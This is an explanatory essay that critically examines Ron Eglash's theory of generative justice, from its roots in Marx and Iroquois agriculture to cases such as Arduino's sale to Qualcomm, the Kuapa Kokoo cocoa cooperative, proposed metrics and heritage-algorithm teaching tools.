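# Ron Eglash's theory of generative justice and its application to technology

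## Alienated value: what Eglash took from Marx and what he rejected

Generative justice is a theory of justice that the American scholar Ron Eglash began to set out in 2013. Its principle is that those who generate value, both people and ecosystems, should share in its benefits, control how they produce it and keep it circulating among themselves. Eglash argues that companies and states mostly take value from its source and return too little for the source to renew itself, which he calls alienation, or extraction. The word alienation comes from Karl Marx, and the theory is easiest to understand through its disagreement with him. Eglash accepts most of Marx's account of the problem but rejects his solution.

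Eglash came to the subject from engineering. He took degrees in cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in machines and living things) and systems engineering, and worked briefly in chip manufacturing in Silicon Valley. According to the University of Michigan, he then did a doctorate under Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science. His fieldwork in Africa led to *African Fractals* (1999), a book about patterns in African design that repeat at different scales. He taught science and technology studies at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State from 1999 to 2018, according to his *Curriculum Vita*, and has been at Michigan since.

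The publication list of the Center for Generative Justice, the project's own organization, begins with a talk in August 2013 and several papers in 2014. Rensselaer was the site of a conference on the idea that year. Eglash gave the full statement in 2016 in two papers for the journal *Teknokultura*, *Of Marx and Makers* and *An Introduction to Generative Justice*. In *Generative Justice*, an editorial for the same journal (de Rivera, Eglash and Hables Gray, 2016), he explains that the idea grew out of work in African, Native American and inner-city communities. These communities had little money but plenty of craft, ecological and expressive wealth, which the usual development projects tended to replace with something worse.

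### Two ideas of value

A village smith who makes knives chooses the steel, decides how to work it, knows who will use the blade, and gets both the payment and the reputation. A worker in a knife factory stamps one part all day at a pace somebody else sets, never meets the user, and earns a wage while the owner keeps the knives and the profit. In 1844, Marx described four separations in the factory worker's position, and a raise does little about most of them. *Computing for Community-Based Economies* (Robinson, Eglash and colleagues, 2025) lists them as separation from the product, from the practice of the work, from one's own creative agency and from other workers.

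Eglash thinks that defining value as price helps to hide what workers lose. For Adam Smith, as Eglash reads him, a commodity is worth the labor it can be exchanged for, which comes down to its price. For Marx, it is worth what it takes to generate it. By Smith's definition, the factory owner who sells the knives owns the proceeds and the workers have lost nothing, but by Marx's, part of the profit is unpaid work. Money makes this hard to see, whereas workers would notice a boss keeping a thousand ears of corn for every ten they got.

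Eglash simplifies both Smith and Marx. Smith also wrote that no society can flourish while most of its members are poor, which is hard to reconcile with Eglash's claim that Smith wanted returns to workers kept at the minimum. Marx distinguished value, which in his technical sense only labor creates, from wealth, to which nature also contributes. Eglash quotes Marx's remark about nature and wealth, but then describes both labor and nature as sources of value. He needs a broader sense of "value" than Marx's because he wants it to cover labor value, ecological value (living soil, biodiversity) and expressive value (free speech, art, sexuality, spirituality).

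### Why labor and nature are different from money

In *Generative Justice*, a 2014 essay for the magazine *Tikkun*, Eglash remarks that two dollar bills in a closet will never produce a third, whereas labor and nature renew themselves. He takes the physics of this renewal from Erwin Schrödinger, who asked in *What Is Life?* (1944) how organisms stay ordered when the second law of thermodynamics has isolated systems drifting toward disorder. Schrödinger answered that an organism feeds on "negative entropy," taking in ordered matter and energy and getting rid of disorder. Eglash finds similar loops of self-renewal at every scale, from molecules that catalyze their own production to ecosystems that assemble themselves.

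Farming taps into such a loop. A farmer who eats the crop and returns the waste to the field joins the cycle, but shipping the crop to a distant city and returning nothing depletes the soil. The German chemist Justus von Liebig argued for putting sewage back on farmland, at first because he believed that a "vital force" animated living soil. Marx drew on him in *Capital* when he wrote that capitalist agriculture robs the soil as well as the worker. Soil scientists no longer believe in a vital force, but the practical point has held up, since soil is a web of bacteria, fungi, nematodes and decaying matter that can lose nutrients faster than it regains them.

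The biology may be a weak basis for moral claims. Organisms do not make something out of nothing; nearly all of them live on sunlight. In one of the journal's published reviews of *An Introduction to Generative Justice*, the reviewer complained that negative entropy expressed the "Deistic anxieties of theoretical physicists" more than it explained anything. A bigger difficulty is that a cycle can renew itself and still be unjust. A landlord could compost all the waste on an estate and still let the tenants starve. Eglash himself warns that a perfectly circular economy could suit a "green dictatorship". The justice in generative justice therefore has to come from the claims of the people in the cycle, and the biology is an analogy.

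### The argument against central extraction

If unalienated work mattered so much to Marx, why did he want the state to collect everything? Eglash's reply runs through both 2016 papers and comes down to five steps:

1. Labor and nature generate value. Capital and the state only move it around.
2. Some Indigenous societies, such as the Iroquois, circulated that value without alienating it.
3. Marx admired those societies but thought their production too poor to sustain a good life. Capitalism had to build up productivity first, and a central state then had to gather the wealth and redistribute it.
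4. Indigenous farming was in fact highly productive.
5. So central extraction is unnecessary.

He cites the Soviet Union as evidence that it is also harmful. Work for the state alienated people as thoroughly as work for a factory owner, farms used artificial phosphorus and never returned organic waste to the land, and officials suppressed genetics in favor of Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity. This is a strong case against a one-party command economy, but a much weaker one against a democracy that taxes and spends, which Eglash's *Tikkun* essay also classes as "distributive justice".

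### The Iroquois farm

Eglash's main example is the Iroquois, or Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of originally five nations in what is now New York State. He describes their farming at about the time the first European colonists arrived as a set of cycles, each inside a larger one. In the field, bacteria on bean roots fix nitrogen that feeds the corn, the corn gives the beans a stalk to climb, and the broad leaves of the squash keep down weeds and hold in moisture. Clan mothers organized labor collectives so that every family's plot had a full workforce. Families kept most of the harvest, and common plots supplied public events. An all-male council distributed land to the clans, but the clan mothers chose its members and could remove a biased one, which they called "knocking off the horns". This gave the women who organized the farm work power over the men who allocated the land. The nations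 were in turn part of the confederacy. Eglash calls this nesting of cycles recursive depth.

Agronomists have measured the innermost cycle, and their results only partly match the diagram. Mt.Pleasant (2016), in *Food Yields and Nutrient Analyses of the Three Sisters*, used three years of field trials at two New York sites to estimate crop yields. A hectare of corn, beans and squash together gave 12.25 million kilocalories, enough to feed about 13.4 people for a year, compared with 13.0 for a hectare of corn alone. The mixture produced no more corn than corn planted by itself (2,933 kilograms against 3,258), and the bean harvest fell from 786 kilograms to 74. The mixture did supply more protein, and Iroquois farmers told an early ethnographer that it saved them time and labor, both good reasons to plant it. But the corn yield shows no sign of the transfer of nitrogen from bean to corn, which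 is the part of the cycle Eglash's model most depends on.

The evidence on soil supports Eglash better. *Resetting Archaeological Interpretations of Precontact Indigenous Agriculture* (Hart and Winchell-Sweeney, 2023) indicates that farmers at three ancestral Mohawk villages of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries kept up soil nitrogen for as long as each village lasted. The study analyzed charred corn kernels for nitrogen-15, a heavier isotope that tends to be more abundant in plants grown on nitrogen-rich soil. Archaeologists had long supposed that Iroquois farmers exhausted their fields and that this was one reason villages moved every 20 to 40 years. The soil probably stayed fertile because farmers planted in hand-built mounds and never plowed, which left the organic matter in the ground. The Iroquois therefore do seem to have farmed without depleting their soil, though perhaps more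 by not disturbing it than by returning nutrients to it.

### Was it productive enough?

In *The Paradox of Plows and Productivity* (2011), Mt.Pleasant calculated that Iroquois farmers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries got three to five times more grain per acre than European wheat farmers, partly because they did not plow and partly because corn yields more than wheat. Her figures are at the high end, and Hart and Winchell-Sweeney compare her estimate of 25 to 50 bushels an acre across eastern North America with rival estimates of around 10. Their isotope data support her on soil fertility but can't be used to measure yields.

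That is enough to refute the idea that Indigenous production meant bare subsistence, but it doesn't establish Eglash's step 5. American corn growers now average more than 170 bushels an acre with hybrid seed and synthetic nitrogen, and a modern city would need some way to make up the difference. Yield per acre also doesn't measure hours of work, and toil was half of what Marx objected to.

Eglash's other evidence is crop breeding. Over some ten thousand years, Native American farmers turned teosinte, a wild grass with a barely edible head the size of a little finger, into hundreds of kinds of corn. They also domesticated potatoes, tomatoes and cocoa. Eglash compares this inventiveness to the industrial revolution, which is an excellent reply to anyone who thinks of these cultures as static, but the history is weak evidence about supply. Corn reached the northeast about 2,300 years ago and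 took another 1,600 years to become the main source of calories there, so we can infer little from it about what such a system could deliver to a growing population in a decade. Societies that weren't egalitarian also relied on these crops. The Inca and Aztec states fed large populations on potatoes and corn while levying labor and tribute. In an editorial he co-wrote, Eglash concedes that generative production may fall short of industrial farming by the usual measures. That seems about right, and it is much more cautious than step 4.

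### The constitution

Eglash also wrote in 2016 that the Iroquois confederacy had "at least an inspirational influence" on framers such as Jefferson and Franklin, a claim he would do better to drop. By 2025 Robinson and colleagues had made it stronger, writing that the founders cited the confederacy as inspiration for the constitution and crediting the Iroquois with "inspiring the birth of democracy".

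Few historians of the founding would accept this claim. Gordon Wood called the influence fanciful, according to the law blog Turtle Talk (*Gordon Wood Labels Iroquois Influence on the Framers “Fanciful”*). Jack Rakove doubted it in a 2005 exchange on the History News Network, where he was criticizing the writer Charles Mann. Mann replied that he had criticized the claim too. The legal scholar Erik Jensen went furthest, calling it "nonsense" in an abstract on Legal History Blog, *Jensen on HLR and Iroquois Influence* (2016). Johansen and Grinde, Eglash's source, disagree, and for them the only open questions are how the influence traveled and how far it reached. They can point to a long record of contact between colonial leaders and Native peoples, but contact does not establish a debt in constitutional design, and the stronger wording of 2025 goes beyond the evidence. Eglash's theory does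 not need the claim, because whether clan mothers could recall a council member does not depend on what Franklin thought.

### Another branch of science

In *Computing for generative justice*, Eglash (2021) uses an example from mathematics to counter the impression that all this is nostalgia. According to Euler's formula, the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians could have given up the formula or narrowed the definition of a polyhedron. They defended the formula, and each defense made it harder to go back. Eglash argues that whole sciences fork in the same way. Europe's sciences grew up alongside factories and empires. Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, for example, cited Smith on the division of labor when he described his machine. Indigenous societies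 took a fork that led to techniques for keeping cycles going.

This makes the theory decolonial, in the sense that it treats Indigenous knowledge as a separate branch that is still growing and that engineers can learn from now, rather than as an early stage that Europe outgrew. Eglash, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Computational reparations as generative justice*, derive "reparations" from Latin roots that mean to make generative again. Eglash also insists that unalienated does not mean natural. He writes that talk of natural labor has too often supported fixed gender roles and racial separation, and that people can create unalienated value with digital circuits as easily as with soil. The weak point is the word "Indigenous", which puts many different societies on one branch. Eglash admits that not all of them were egalitarian, but the picture of a single fork can show little of that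 variation.

### The later Marx, and Ostrom's rules

Marx may be less of an opponent than Eglash supposes. The argument's picture of Marx as a centralizer comes from the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, while his admiration for the Iroquois appears in notebooks from the early 1880s. In 1881 the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich asked him whether the peasant commune had to perish before socialism could arrive. He replied that the account in *Capital* covered western Europe only, and that the commune could be the starting point of Russia's regeneration if it survived the forces attacking it. Kevin Anderson, in *Marx at the Margins* (2010), reads this as the end of Marx's belief in a single path for every society. Kohei Saito, in *Marx in the Anthropocene* (2023), argues that Marx ended up a communist who had given up on growth, but one short letter and its drafts are thin evidence for that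 claim. Even on Anderson's more modest reading, step 3 describes the Marx of the *Manifesto* and of Soviet doctrine and omits the later Marx, whose views were moving closer to Eglash's.

There was another reason for centralizing, which the productivity of farms does not address. Robinson and colleagues take from the economist Radoslav Selucky the argument that if workplaces keep their autonomy, skilled workers will refuse equal pay, firms will compete, and capitalism will return. They grant that organizing from the bottom up does not remove the problem.

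Here the theory leans on Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied commons, meaning resources that a community shares and governs by its own rules. The standard fear is that each user gains by taking a little more until nothing is left. Ostrom and her colleagues found irrigators in Nepal and lobster fishers in Maine who had avoided this by governing themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight features of the arrangements that lasted:

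- clear limits on who may use the resource
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say for users in changing the rules
- monitors who answer to the users
- penalties that start small and rise
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that lets users organize themselves
- for larger systems, small bodies nested inside bigger ones

Eglash suggests that Ostrom's design principles "could well be the ground rules for generative justice". He picks out the users' power to change the rules and the nesting of smaller groups within larger ones, both familiar from the Iroquois case, and repeats Ostrom's warning against treating the list as a panacea. He says less about the limits on membership, which exclude outsiders, or about the need for a government that tolerates the arrangement. Ostrom's classic cases are also mostly small. Robinson and colleagues accept that going from a fishing village to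 a modern city will take "a far more complex set of mechanisms", but they bet that computers can handle much of the complexity.

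## Generative justice: the definition and its hard cases

In 2016 Eglash put his principle into the form of three rights. They belong to whoever generates value, and he means that to include non-humans:

- The right to generate unalienated value and to benefit from it directly. The knife factory fails here, because the owner keeps both the knives and the profit. So does a state that takes the whole product and sends some of it back later.
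- The right of those who generate value to create their own conditions of production. A good wage isn't enough if somebody else sets the pace and the method. Eglash also relies on this right to protect reproductive freedom and sexual orientation, because people who want to restrict both can use talk of a "life force" too.
- The right of communities to keep value circulating in ways that sustain themselves. A happy workshop that strips its forest bare fails here.

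Eglash is a little uneasy about the word "rights" because it suggests that a court or government enforces them. He points out that gay activists during the AIDS epidemic changed scientific practice by mobilizing, not by passing laws. He doesn't object to regulation that helps.

When somebody extracts one of the three kinds of value, an observer would notice its opposite, which is poverty for labor value, pollution for ecological value, and the violation of human rights for expressive value. The Center for Generative Justice's *Introduction*, which calls expressive value "social value", lists overfished lakes, dull and underpaid work, and social networks full of misinformation as examples of extraction.

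Taking too much for the source to renew itself and taking away control are different wrongs, and one can occur without the other. Suppose a factory pays well, keeps reasonable hours and sends its workers home healthy. Their ability to regenerate is undamaged, but they still control nothing about their work. Under the 2016 definition, this is an injustice. Otherwise the theory would leave out most of what Marx was complaining about. With soil, we can measure whether it is losing nutrients, but it can't set its own conditions of production in any ordinary sense, though Eglash says that plants and bugs "vote with their feet". In practice, then, the theory's main test is regeneration for farming and control for work.

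### Distributive justice and other neighbors

Eglash presents generative justice as the alternative to distributive justice, by which he means an arrangement where a central body collects value and then hands it out. Philosophers use "distributive justice" for any theory of fair shares, and the best-known one, by John Rawls, doesn't match Eglash's description. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that economic inequalities have to benefit the worst-off. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) he rejected welfare-state capitalism because it lets a small class own most of the productive assets and then compensates everybody else. He preferred either a "property-owning democracy", which spreads capital and skills widely from the start, or a liberal form of socialism. Like Eglash, then, Rawls cared about who owns the means of production before any redistribution.

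Eglash goes further than Rawls on the quality of work and on what people owe to soil and forests. But he has no way to compare one community with another. A cooperative on rich soil and one on poor soil can each keep all the value they generate, and the second will still be much poorer. It is also unclear what someone too ill to generate much value could claim, since the rights belong to generators. Robinson and colleagues sensibly concede that assistance programs and universal human rights need state, federal and global institutions. Generative justice therefore needs some distributive justice alongside it.

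Restorative justice, in which offenders, victims and their community meet to repair the harm from a crime, is closer to generative justice, and Eglash counts it among the bottom-up forms he wants to unite. But it starts from a wrong, whereas his theory is mostly about everyday production. A circular economy turns waste back into raw material, but the "green dictatorship" Eglash warns of could do that too. Peer production is the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's term for work like Wikipedia, which volunteers make together and share as a commons. Such work can have no bosses and still pay nobody and do nothing for the soil.

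Robinson and colleagues say that the economy they want most closely resembles the solidarity economy, a network of worker-owned firms, cooperatives and mutual aid. The best reason for a new name is that Eglash brings labor, ecology and expression under one principle, so that a gain in one can't justify a loss in another.

### "Orthogonal" to capitalism and communism

Eglash calls generative justice "orthogonal" to the line that runs from capitalism to communism, so a country's position on one axis should not predict its position on the other. His evidence is that people have had to fight for composted soil, open-source software and reproductive rights under both private and state ownership. He also describes Seeed Studio, an electronics company in Shenzhen that runs hackathons much as a New York startup would. It encourages its customers to measure air quality, a sensitive subject for the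 Chinese government.

Eglash's claim that generative justice is independent of the axis from capitalism to communism works better for compost than for labor. Workers' control over their conditions depends a good deal on who owns the workplace, which is what that axis measures. Workplaces owned by absentee shareholders or state ministries would score badly on generative justice and worker cooperatives would score well, so the two measures are not independent. Eglash's weaker claim, that both systems extract value and both leave some room for alternatives, is easier to defend.

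### Recursive depth and basins of attraction

A compost heap is a single loop, without the recursive depth of the Iroquois farm. Eglash developed this idea of nested cycles with David Banks, a colleague at Rensselaer, in a 2014 paper that Banks summarizes in *Anti-Authoritarian Metrics* (2016). They started from the anthropologist Chris Kelty's "recursive public", a group that maintains the means of its own existence, such as programmers who write the free software they use to talk to each other. Kelty excluded any group that keeps what it produces out of the public domain. Eglash and Banks treated the category as a matter of degree, which let them include cases like Ubuntu Linux. Ubuntu's code is open, but the company behind it also has to give users access to popular services that conflict with its philosophy.

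Depth matters because a small loop is vulnerable to whatever surrounds it. Eglash explains this with the "basin of attraction", a term from the mathematics of changing systems for the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same state, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. In his example, farmers spray pesticides, pests become resistant, and farmers spray more, which makes the pests more resistant still and moves the farm toward ecological disaster. He thinks exploitation and sexism pull on well-meaning projects in a similar way, and that enough nested loops could create a pull in the other direction. This could become a quantitative model for farms, but for workplaces it is so far a metaphor.

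### Three cycles around a circuit board

Eglash's main modern example is Arduino, a small programmable circuit board from Italy that lets people without engineering training build devices with sensors, lights and motors. The company publishes the design, and anyone may copy it, change it and sell the result, provided they credit Arduino and publish their own version on the same terms. By 2014 Arduino had sold about 1.2 million boards, and roughly twice as many were in circulation, including independent copies.

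Eglash diagrams the production of these boards as three linked cycles. Factories make the chips and other components, mostly through monotonous work at low wages, and he labels this cycle as extraction. Hobbyists share code and designs for free, and the results include low-cost medical devices built by nurses and a radiation detector that Japanese activists used to challenge official safety claims after the Fukushima disaster. Hybrid firms such as SparkFun in Colorado fall between the factories and the hobbyists. They sell boards for profit but keep the designs open and do much of the work by hand.

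The hybrid firms are the interesting case because they pay people. Eglash once soldered boards in Silicon Valley for low pay and later wrote chip-design software for high pay. He remembers that the programmers had creative offices while the assembly line was in a separate building, a separation companies justified partly by their fear of losing trade secrets. A company that gives its designs away has less reason to separate assemblers from programmers. Eglash quotes a SparkFun technician who started on the production floor in 2007, kept crossing the hallway to ask the engineers for five minutes, and ended up designing test equipment.

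The mechanism is plausible, but one enthusiastic employee on a company website is not much evidence about the company. Eglash has somewhat better evidence from a study of 19 independent digital firms that supplied Britain's public broadcasters. At those firms, a collaborative approach did not necessarily make jobs insecure and could go with real commitments to staff. But most hybrids don't have a public broadcaster as a customer. Robinson and colleagues are more cautious than Eglash was in 2016. They call the hybrid firms "quasi-unalienated" and point out that the workers don't own them.

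### Qualcomm buys Arduino

The open license had already held up in one dispute. In 2015 Arduino's former manufacturing partner claimed the brand and tried to stop distributors from buying "Arduino" boards from anyone else. Because the design was open, the manufacturer could restrict only the name, so Arduino's co-founder Massimo Banzi joined with Seeed to sell boards as "Genuino."

A harder test came in October 2025, when the American chipmaker Qualcomm (2025) announced that it would acquire Arduino. Its press note describes the deal as combining Qualcomm's products with Arduino's "vast ecosystem and community", and introduces an Arduino board built on a Qualcomm processor. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm acquires miniature computer maker Arduino* (2025). Volunteers had done much to build that community by writing code and sharing projects,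 but the open license gave them no right to vote on the sale or share in the proceeds.

A month later Arduino changed its terms of service. According to an Ars Technica report quoted on Slashdot, a new clause forbids users to "translate, decompile or reverse-engineer the Platform" without permission. Adafruit, a New York electronics company, objected loudly. It also criticized a perpetual license over whatever users upload and the monitoring of AI features, and described the result as a corporate service "with deep data extraction built in" (TechSpot's *Qualcomm rewrote Arduino's TOS, and the community is not taking it well*). Arduino replied that the ban covers only its cloud applications and that "Anything that was open, stays open" (WLUG's copy of the Ars Technica story, *Arduino's New Terms of Service Worries Hobbyists Ahead of Qualcomm Acquisition*). Adafruit's founder, Limor Fried,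 was not convinced. Adafruit sells competing products, so its alarm should be discounted somewhat. But it is also one of the hybrid firms that Eglash presents as a model, and its complaint more or less applies his theory to Arduino.

The license did what Eglash said it would. Qualcomm can't take back designs that Arduino has already released, and hobbyists can keep making boards from them without asking permission. In that respect, the community's right to keep value circulating held up well. But the community never had any control over the company, its brand or its cloud services, which are what a buyer gets. Eglash wrote in 2016 that a small company with proprietary technology will eventually grow into a big corporation, while open source allows better kinds of growth. That may still be true of the wider network of Arduino-compatible firms, but for Arduino itself it was wrong, or at least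 stopped being true after a decade.

### Cocoa farmers and Amazonian nut oil

The Ghanaian cocoa cooperative Kuapa Kokoo ought to do better than Arduino if the trouble with Arduino was that its contributors owned nothing. Nana Frimpong Abebrese, whom Eglash describes as a traditional priest, began organizing the farmers in 1993. Twin Trading, a British fair-trade company, lent them money, and they equipped 22 villages with weighing scales, tarpaulins and other basics. In 1998 they launched Divine Chocolate in Britain with help from Twin and others. In Eglash's 2016 account, the cooperative had 65,000 members in about 1,400 villages, owned 45% of Divine, and spent its share of the profits on water, health, schools and the prevention of child labor. He wrote that "it's hard to argue against generative justice" when poor farmers own that much of a multimillion-dollar company.

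In 2020, less than five years after Eglash's paper, the German chocolate maker Ludwig Weinrich took a majority of Divine, and Kuapa Kokoo's share fell from 45% to about 20%. The farmers are still part-owners, as few other cocoa farmers are, but even 45% did not give them control of the company. Kuapa Kokoo is a good example of the right to benefit but a weak one of the right to set the conditions of production, at least once the cocoa has left Ghana.

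Evidence from the Amazon complicates the relation between those two rights. Morsello and colleagues (2012), in *PLoS ONE*, studied communities from five Amazonian societies that sell forest products such as nuts. Some had begun processing the products themselves, for example by pressing nuts into oil, and some had partnerships with companies. Eglash reports that groups that did their own processing without a corporate partner had lower income, less gender equality and less cultural activity. Under his principle, they should have been better off, because they kept more of the work and more of the value.

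He treats this as a basin of attraction, in which the surrounding economy pulls a well-meant project back into extraction. A simpler explanation is that oil-pressing takes capital, equipment and buyers, and a company can supply all three. Morsello and colleagues also found that people had less time for social and cultural activities under every strategy, including partnership, so only the economic losses were specific to working without a partner. These findings are associations in a handful of communities and may partly reflect other differences between them. Still, they suggest that people sometimes have to give up control to get the benefits, and Eglash doesn't specify in his definition which should take priority.

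### Free labor and the dependence on factories

The most serious objection to the theory came in the published peer review of Eglash's *An Introduction to Generative Justice*. Reviewer D asked how a researcher could distinguish progressive uses of a new technology from uses that companies absorb. The reviewer mentioned a 2015 partnership between Arduino and Microsoft, asked who benefits from Arduino's profits, called Eglash's answer "weak and unconvincing" and recommended that he resubmit. Eglash made substantial changes, but the final paper still lists the problem as an open question. The Qualcomm deal suggests that Reviewer D was right to ask about the profits.

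Eglash has a partial reply. He grants that companies often profit from unpaid online work, but denies that bottom-up work has to be a trick. Uber drivers work for an app that someone else owns, while drivers at Green Taxi in Colorado own their unionized cooperative, which uses much the same technology. This is a good answer to the claim that all such work is exploitation. But Green Taxi differs from Uber in who owns it, and if ownership is the criterion for generative justice, Arduino and SparkFun fail it.

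A related complaint is that the hybrids depend on extraction. SparkFun imports its bare circuit boards from ordinary factories, and nobody makes microchips by hand. Eglash replies that almost any attempt at generative justice has to start this way, and that the connection can be used to put pressure on companies. Adafruit tried to avoid components containing tantalum, a metal mined in Central African conflict zones. The Harry Potter Alliance, a network of fans, campaigned for four years until Warner Bros. agreed to use fair-trade chocolate in its Potter franchise. These are improvements in what companies buy, but they gave chip workers no more control over their jobs. If hybrids are a path out of extraction, the extractive share of production should fall over time, but Eglash offers no figures on whether it does.

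### Is the definition circular?

Robinson and colleagues say that unalienated value is "recursively defined" as whatever makes just and sustainable value generation possible. This sounds circular, because we have to know whether an arrangement's value is unalienated to judge whether the arrangement is just, and vice versa.

Recursive definitions are acceptable in mathematics as long as they stop somewhere. The factorial of a number *n* is *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1, and the recursion stops because the factorial of 0 is defined as 1. Robinson and colleagues have a possible stopping point in Marx's four separations, though they don't label it as one. A researcher can ask workers whether they have a say in what they make, how they make it, what they contribute creatively and whom they work with, without first deciding whether the firm is just. Soil chemistry could serve the same purpose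 for ecological value. Expressive value is harder to assess this way, though restrictions on speech are at least visible. The definition is therefore repairable, but researchers can't use the version in the 2025 paper to settle a disputed case.

### Looking for an independent test

Most of the work on generative justice is qualitative, and much of it comes from people close to Eglash. The Center for Generative Justice lists fifteen works by other authors, including *On Generative Justice* (2025) by Will Ruddick, who works on community currencies in Kenya. Five of the fifteen come from the same 2016 special issue as Eglash's introduction. The list shows interest in the theory, but it doesn't show that anyone has tested it.

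The special issue did include two attempts at a metric. Banks proposes "recursivity", which is higher the better a system reuses its outputs as inputs. He contrasts it with efficiency, using the example of a recycling program in Sri Lanka where several companies each collected a different material in their own trucks. When someone at a conference asked why they didn't centralize the work, the engineer who had described the program answered that the jobs and the simplicity mattered as much as the amount recycled. That is a fair point, but Banks gives no way to calculate recursivity, and a system that reuses its outputs well can still harm people. For example, a mining company reuses its outputs when it pays its workers in tokens and takes the tokens back at the company store. Banks could exclude this case because his list of the qualities of recursivity includes sharing, mutual trust and individual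 autonomy, but then he would be judging the system by those qualities, and measuring reuse would add little.

In *Quantitative Metrics for Generative Justice*, Callahan, Hathaway and Krishnamoorthy (2016) tried to detect injustice inside a group that has no boss, using Shannon entropy, which ecologists use to measure species diversity. They multiplied each ethnic group's share *p* of the total by log₂(1/*p*), then added the results. Four equal groups score 2, and a total that comes entirely from one group scores 0. They applied this measure to a school software project at Rensselaer, counting blog posts as contributions. The membership scored 0.99, the posts 0.68, and the posts adjusted for the size of each group 0.22. Black and Hispanic members had posted less than their share of the membership would predict.

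The metric is useful to a project that wants to understand itself, but it measures who contributes and not who gains. A company that extracted free work from a perfectly mixed crowd would get the top score. (The paper's worked example uses natural logarithms, which would make the maximum 1.39 and not 2, so the scale of the other figures is uncertain.) Callahan and colleagues say that they were exploring how to build a metric and did not test it against any independent variable.

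Ownership is a better test than either metric because an outsider can look it up without having a view on justice. It would have distinguished Green Taxi from Uber and shown that both Arduino and Divine could pass to a new owner. But the test is incomplete. The sociologist Sally Hacker found that sexism persisted at Mondragon, a Spanish federation of firms with over 80,000 workers, even though the workers own the firms. Ownership also doesn't show how a firm treats the soil. Still, when someone claims that a hybrid firm is generative, the most informative question is whether the people who generate the value could stop the firm's sale.

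## Design and computing: work with students and artisans

Control of a business or craft is easier to keep than to win back after a sale, and Eglash's practical work mostly starts with people who still have it. His closest collaborator is Audrey Bennett, a design scholar at the University of Michigan. Designers usually begin with a problem and ask the people who have it what they need. In *Computational reparations as generative justice*, Eglash, Bennett and their colleagues object that this approach treats those people as experts only on what they lack and leaves the problem itself unexamined. For example, a neighborhood may ask for cheaper gas when the companies that sell it worked to get rid of public transportation.

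Their alternative, "participatory synergy," comes from a 2021 paper that Bennett led. Residents do their own research while experts explore separately, and a project begins where the two meet. Donald Norman, a design theorist known for his work at Apple, had argued that laypeople rarely produce real innovations because they think only of changes to what they already know. Eglash and Bennett reply that experts have blind spots too, and that Norman said little about the suicides at the Chinese factory that assembled Apple's products. This is a fair point about whose problems get noticed, but evidence that laypeople innovate would have to come from the projects.

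Bennett has also written two papers of her own on generative justice. In 2016 she proposed "ethnocomputational creativity" as a framework for STEAM education, which adds the arts to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Eglash cites that paper for the term "heritage algorithm". Her 2021 paper *Agentic Design* uses "agentic" in the older sense of people acting for themselves. Robinson and colleagues recommend the paper to designers who want to make ownership of the means of production central to their work.

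A designer in this group looks for what a community already does well, asks permission to build on it, and gives people tools they can use for their own purposes. Designers and communities don't share the decisions equally. In the group's Detroit project, the artisans chose their equipment and what to make with it, while the researchers picked the city, recruited the artisans, held the grant and supplied the theory.

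### From tree bark to a spiral

A heritage algorithm is a mathematical or computational procedure found in a traditional craft or design. Adinkra cloth from Ghana is a good example because its production also forms the kind of cycle Eglash looks for. Eglash describes how artisans take bark selectively from the badie tree, so that the tree can recover, then pound and soak the bark. This gives a pale liquid, *adinkra aduru* ("adinkra medicine"), that eases pain and inflammation. They strain out the bark, which can then be used to grow mushrooms, and boil the liquid down to a thick black ink for stamping symbols on cloth. People protect the forests that supply the bark because the bark is useful, and they protect other nearby forests for spiritual reasons.

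Eglash acknowledges that the gift economy around the cloth now mixes with cash sales and tourism. He draws on fieldwork to trace where the materials go, but he does not measure how well the trees recover or what the artisans earn.

Some of the symbols contain logarithmic spirals. *Dwennimmen* shows the curled horns of two rams butting heads, and *asase ye duru* ("the earth has weight") uses a pair of spirals to represent protecting the life force. Each turn of a logarithmic spiral multiplies the distance from the center by the same factor, whereas each turn of a coiled rope adds the same width. The formula is *r* = *ae*^(*bθ*), where *r* is the distance from the center, *θ* is the angle turned so far, *a* sets the starting size and *b* sets how quickly the spiral opens.

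A program can closely approximate the horn's spiral with a short loop: move forward, turn by a fixed angle, multiply the step length by a fixed number, and repeat. With turns of 15 degrees and a multiplier of 1.05, 24 steps make a full circle, and each circle is about 3.2 times the size of the one before. A multiplier of 1.02 gives a tighter spiral that grows by a factor of about 1.6 per circle. The program can draw the second horn as a mirror image of the first.

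Snail shells also form roughly logarithmic spirals, without any knowledge of mathematics, and a carver could likewise cut a good spiral by eye. Eglash recalls often hearing that the fractals in African architecture must be unintentional, and he answers with evidence that African designers deliberately repeat patterns at different scales. The meanings of the adinkra spirals suggest that carvers chose the shape deliberately, but this doesn't show that they followed a procedure to make it. The word "algorithm" suits beadwork and braiding better, because the maker repeats a step by hand. The distinction matters less for teaching, since students learn the same mathematics either way.

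### What the classroom studies found

Eglash and his colleagues turn these procedures into online programs called Culturally Situated Design Tools. Besides adinkra, the tools cover cornrows, Native American beadwork, Navajo weaving and the wooden arcs of the Anishinaabe, a group of peoples of the Great Lakes. The team builds each tool in four steps:

1. Get permission from artisans and elders, which goes beyond copyright.
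2. Interview them to understand the craft from their point of view.
3. Translate their practices into equivalent mathematics or computing.
4. Write a program in which students first copy the traditional designs and then invent their own.

Students can then make their designs with laser cutters and 3D printers, and adult artisans often get involved at this stage. In Albany, New York, the owners of local braiding shops took an interest in the cornrow tool. They suggested that students look at the damage that the pH of commercial hair products can do. The team also used students' designs to make 3D-printed mannequin heads for the shops. One student later made and sold her own pH-neutral hair product. Eglash calls this a generative cycle because knowledge that started in the community came back to it in a useful form.

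The best classroom evaluation is *Fractal Simulations of African Design in Pre-College Computing Education* (2011). As Eglash summarizes it, the study compared two sections of a tenth-grade computer science class in which about 75% of the students belonged to minorities and more than half were girls. For six days, one section used a website about African fractals while the other used ordinary fractal websites with interactive applets. The first section scored higher on a test afterward, a difference statistically significant at the .001 level.

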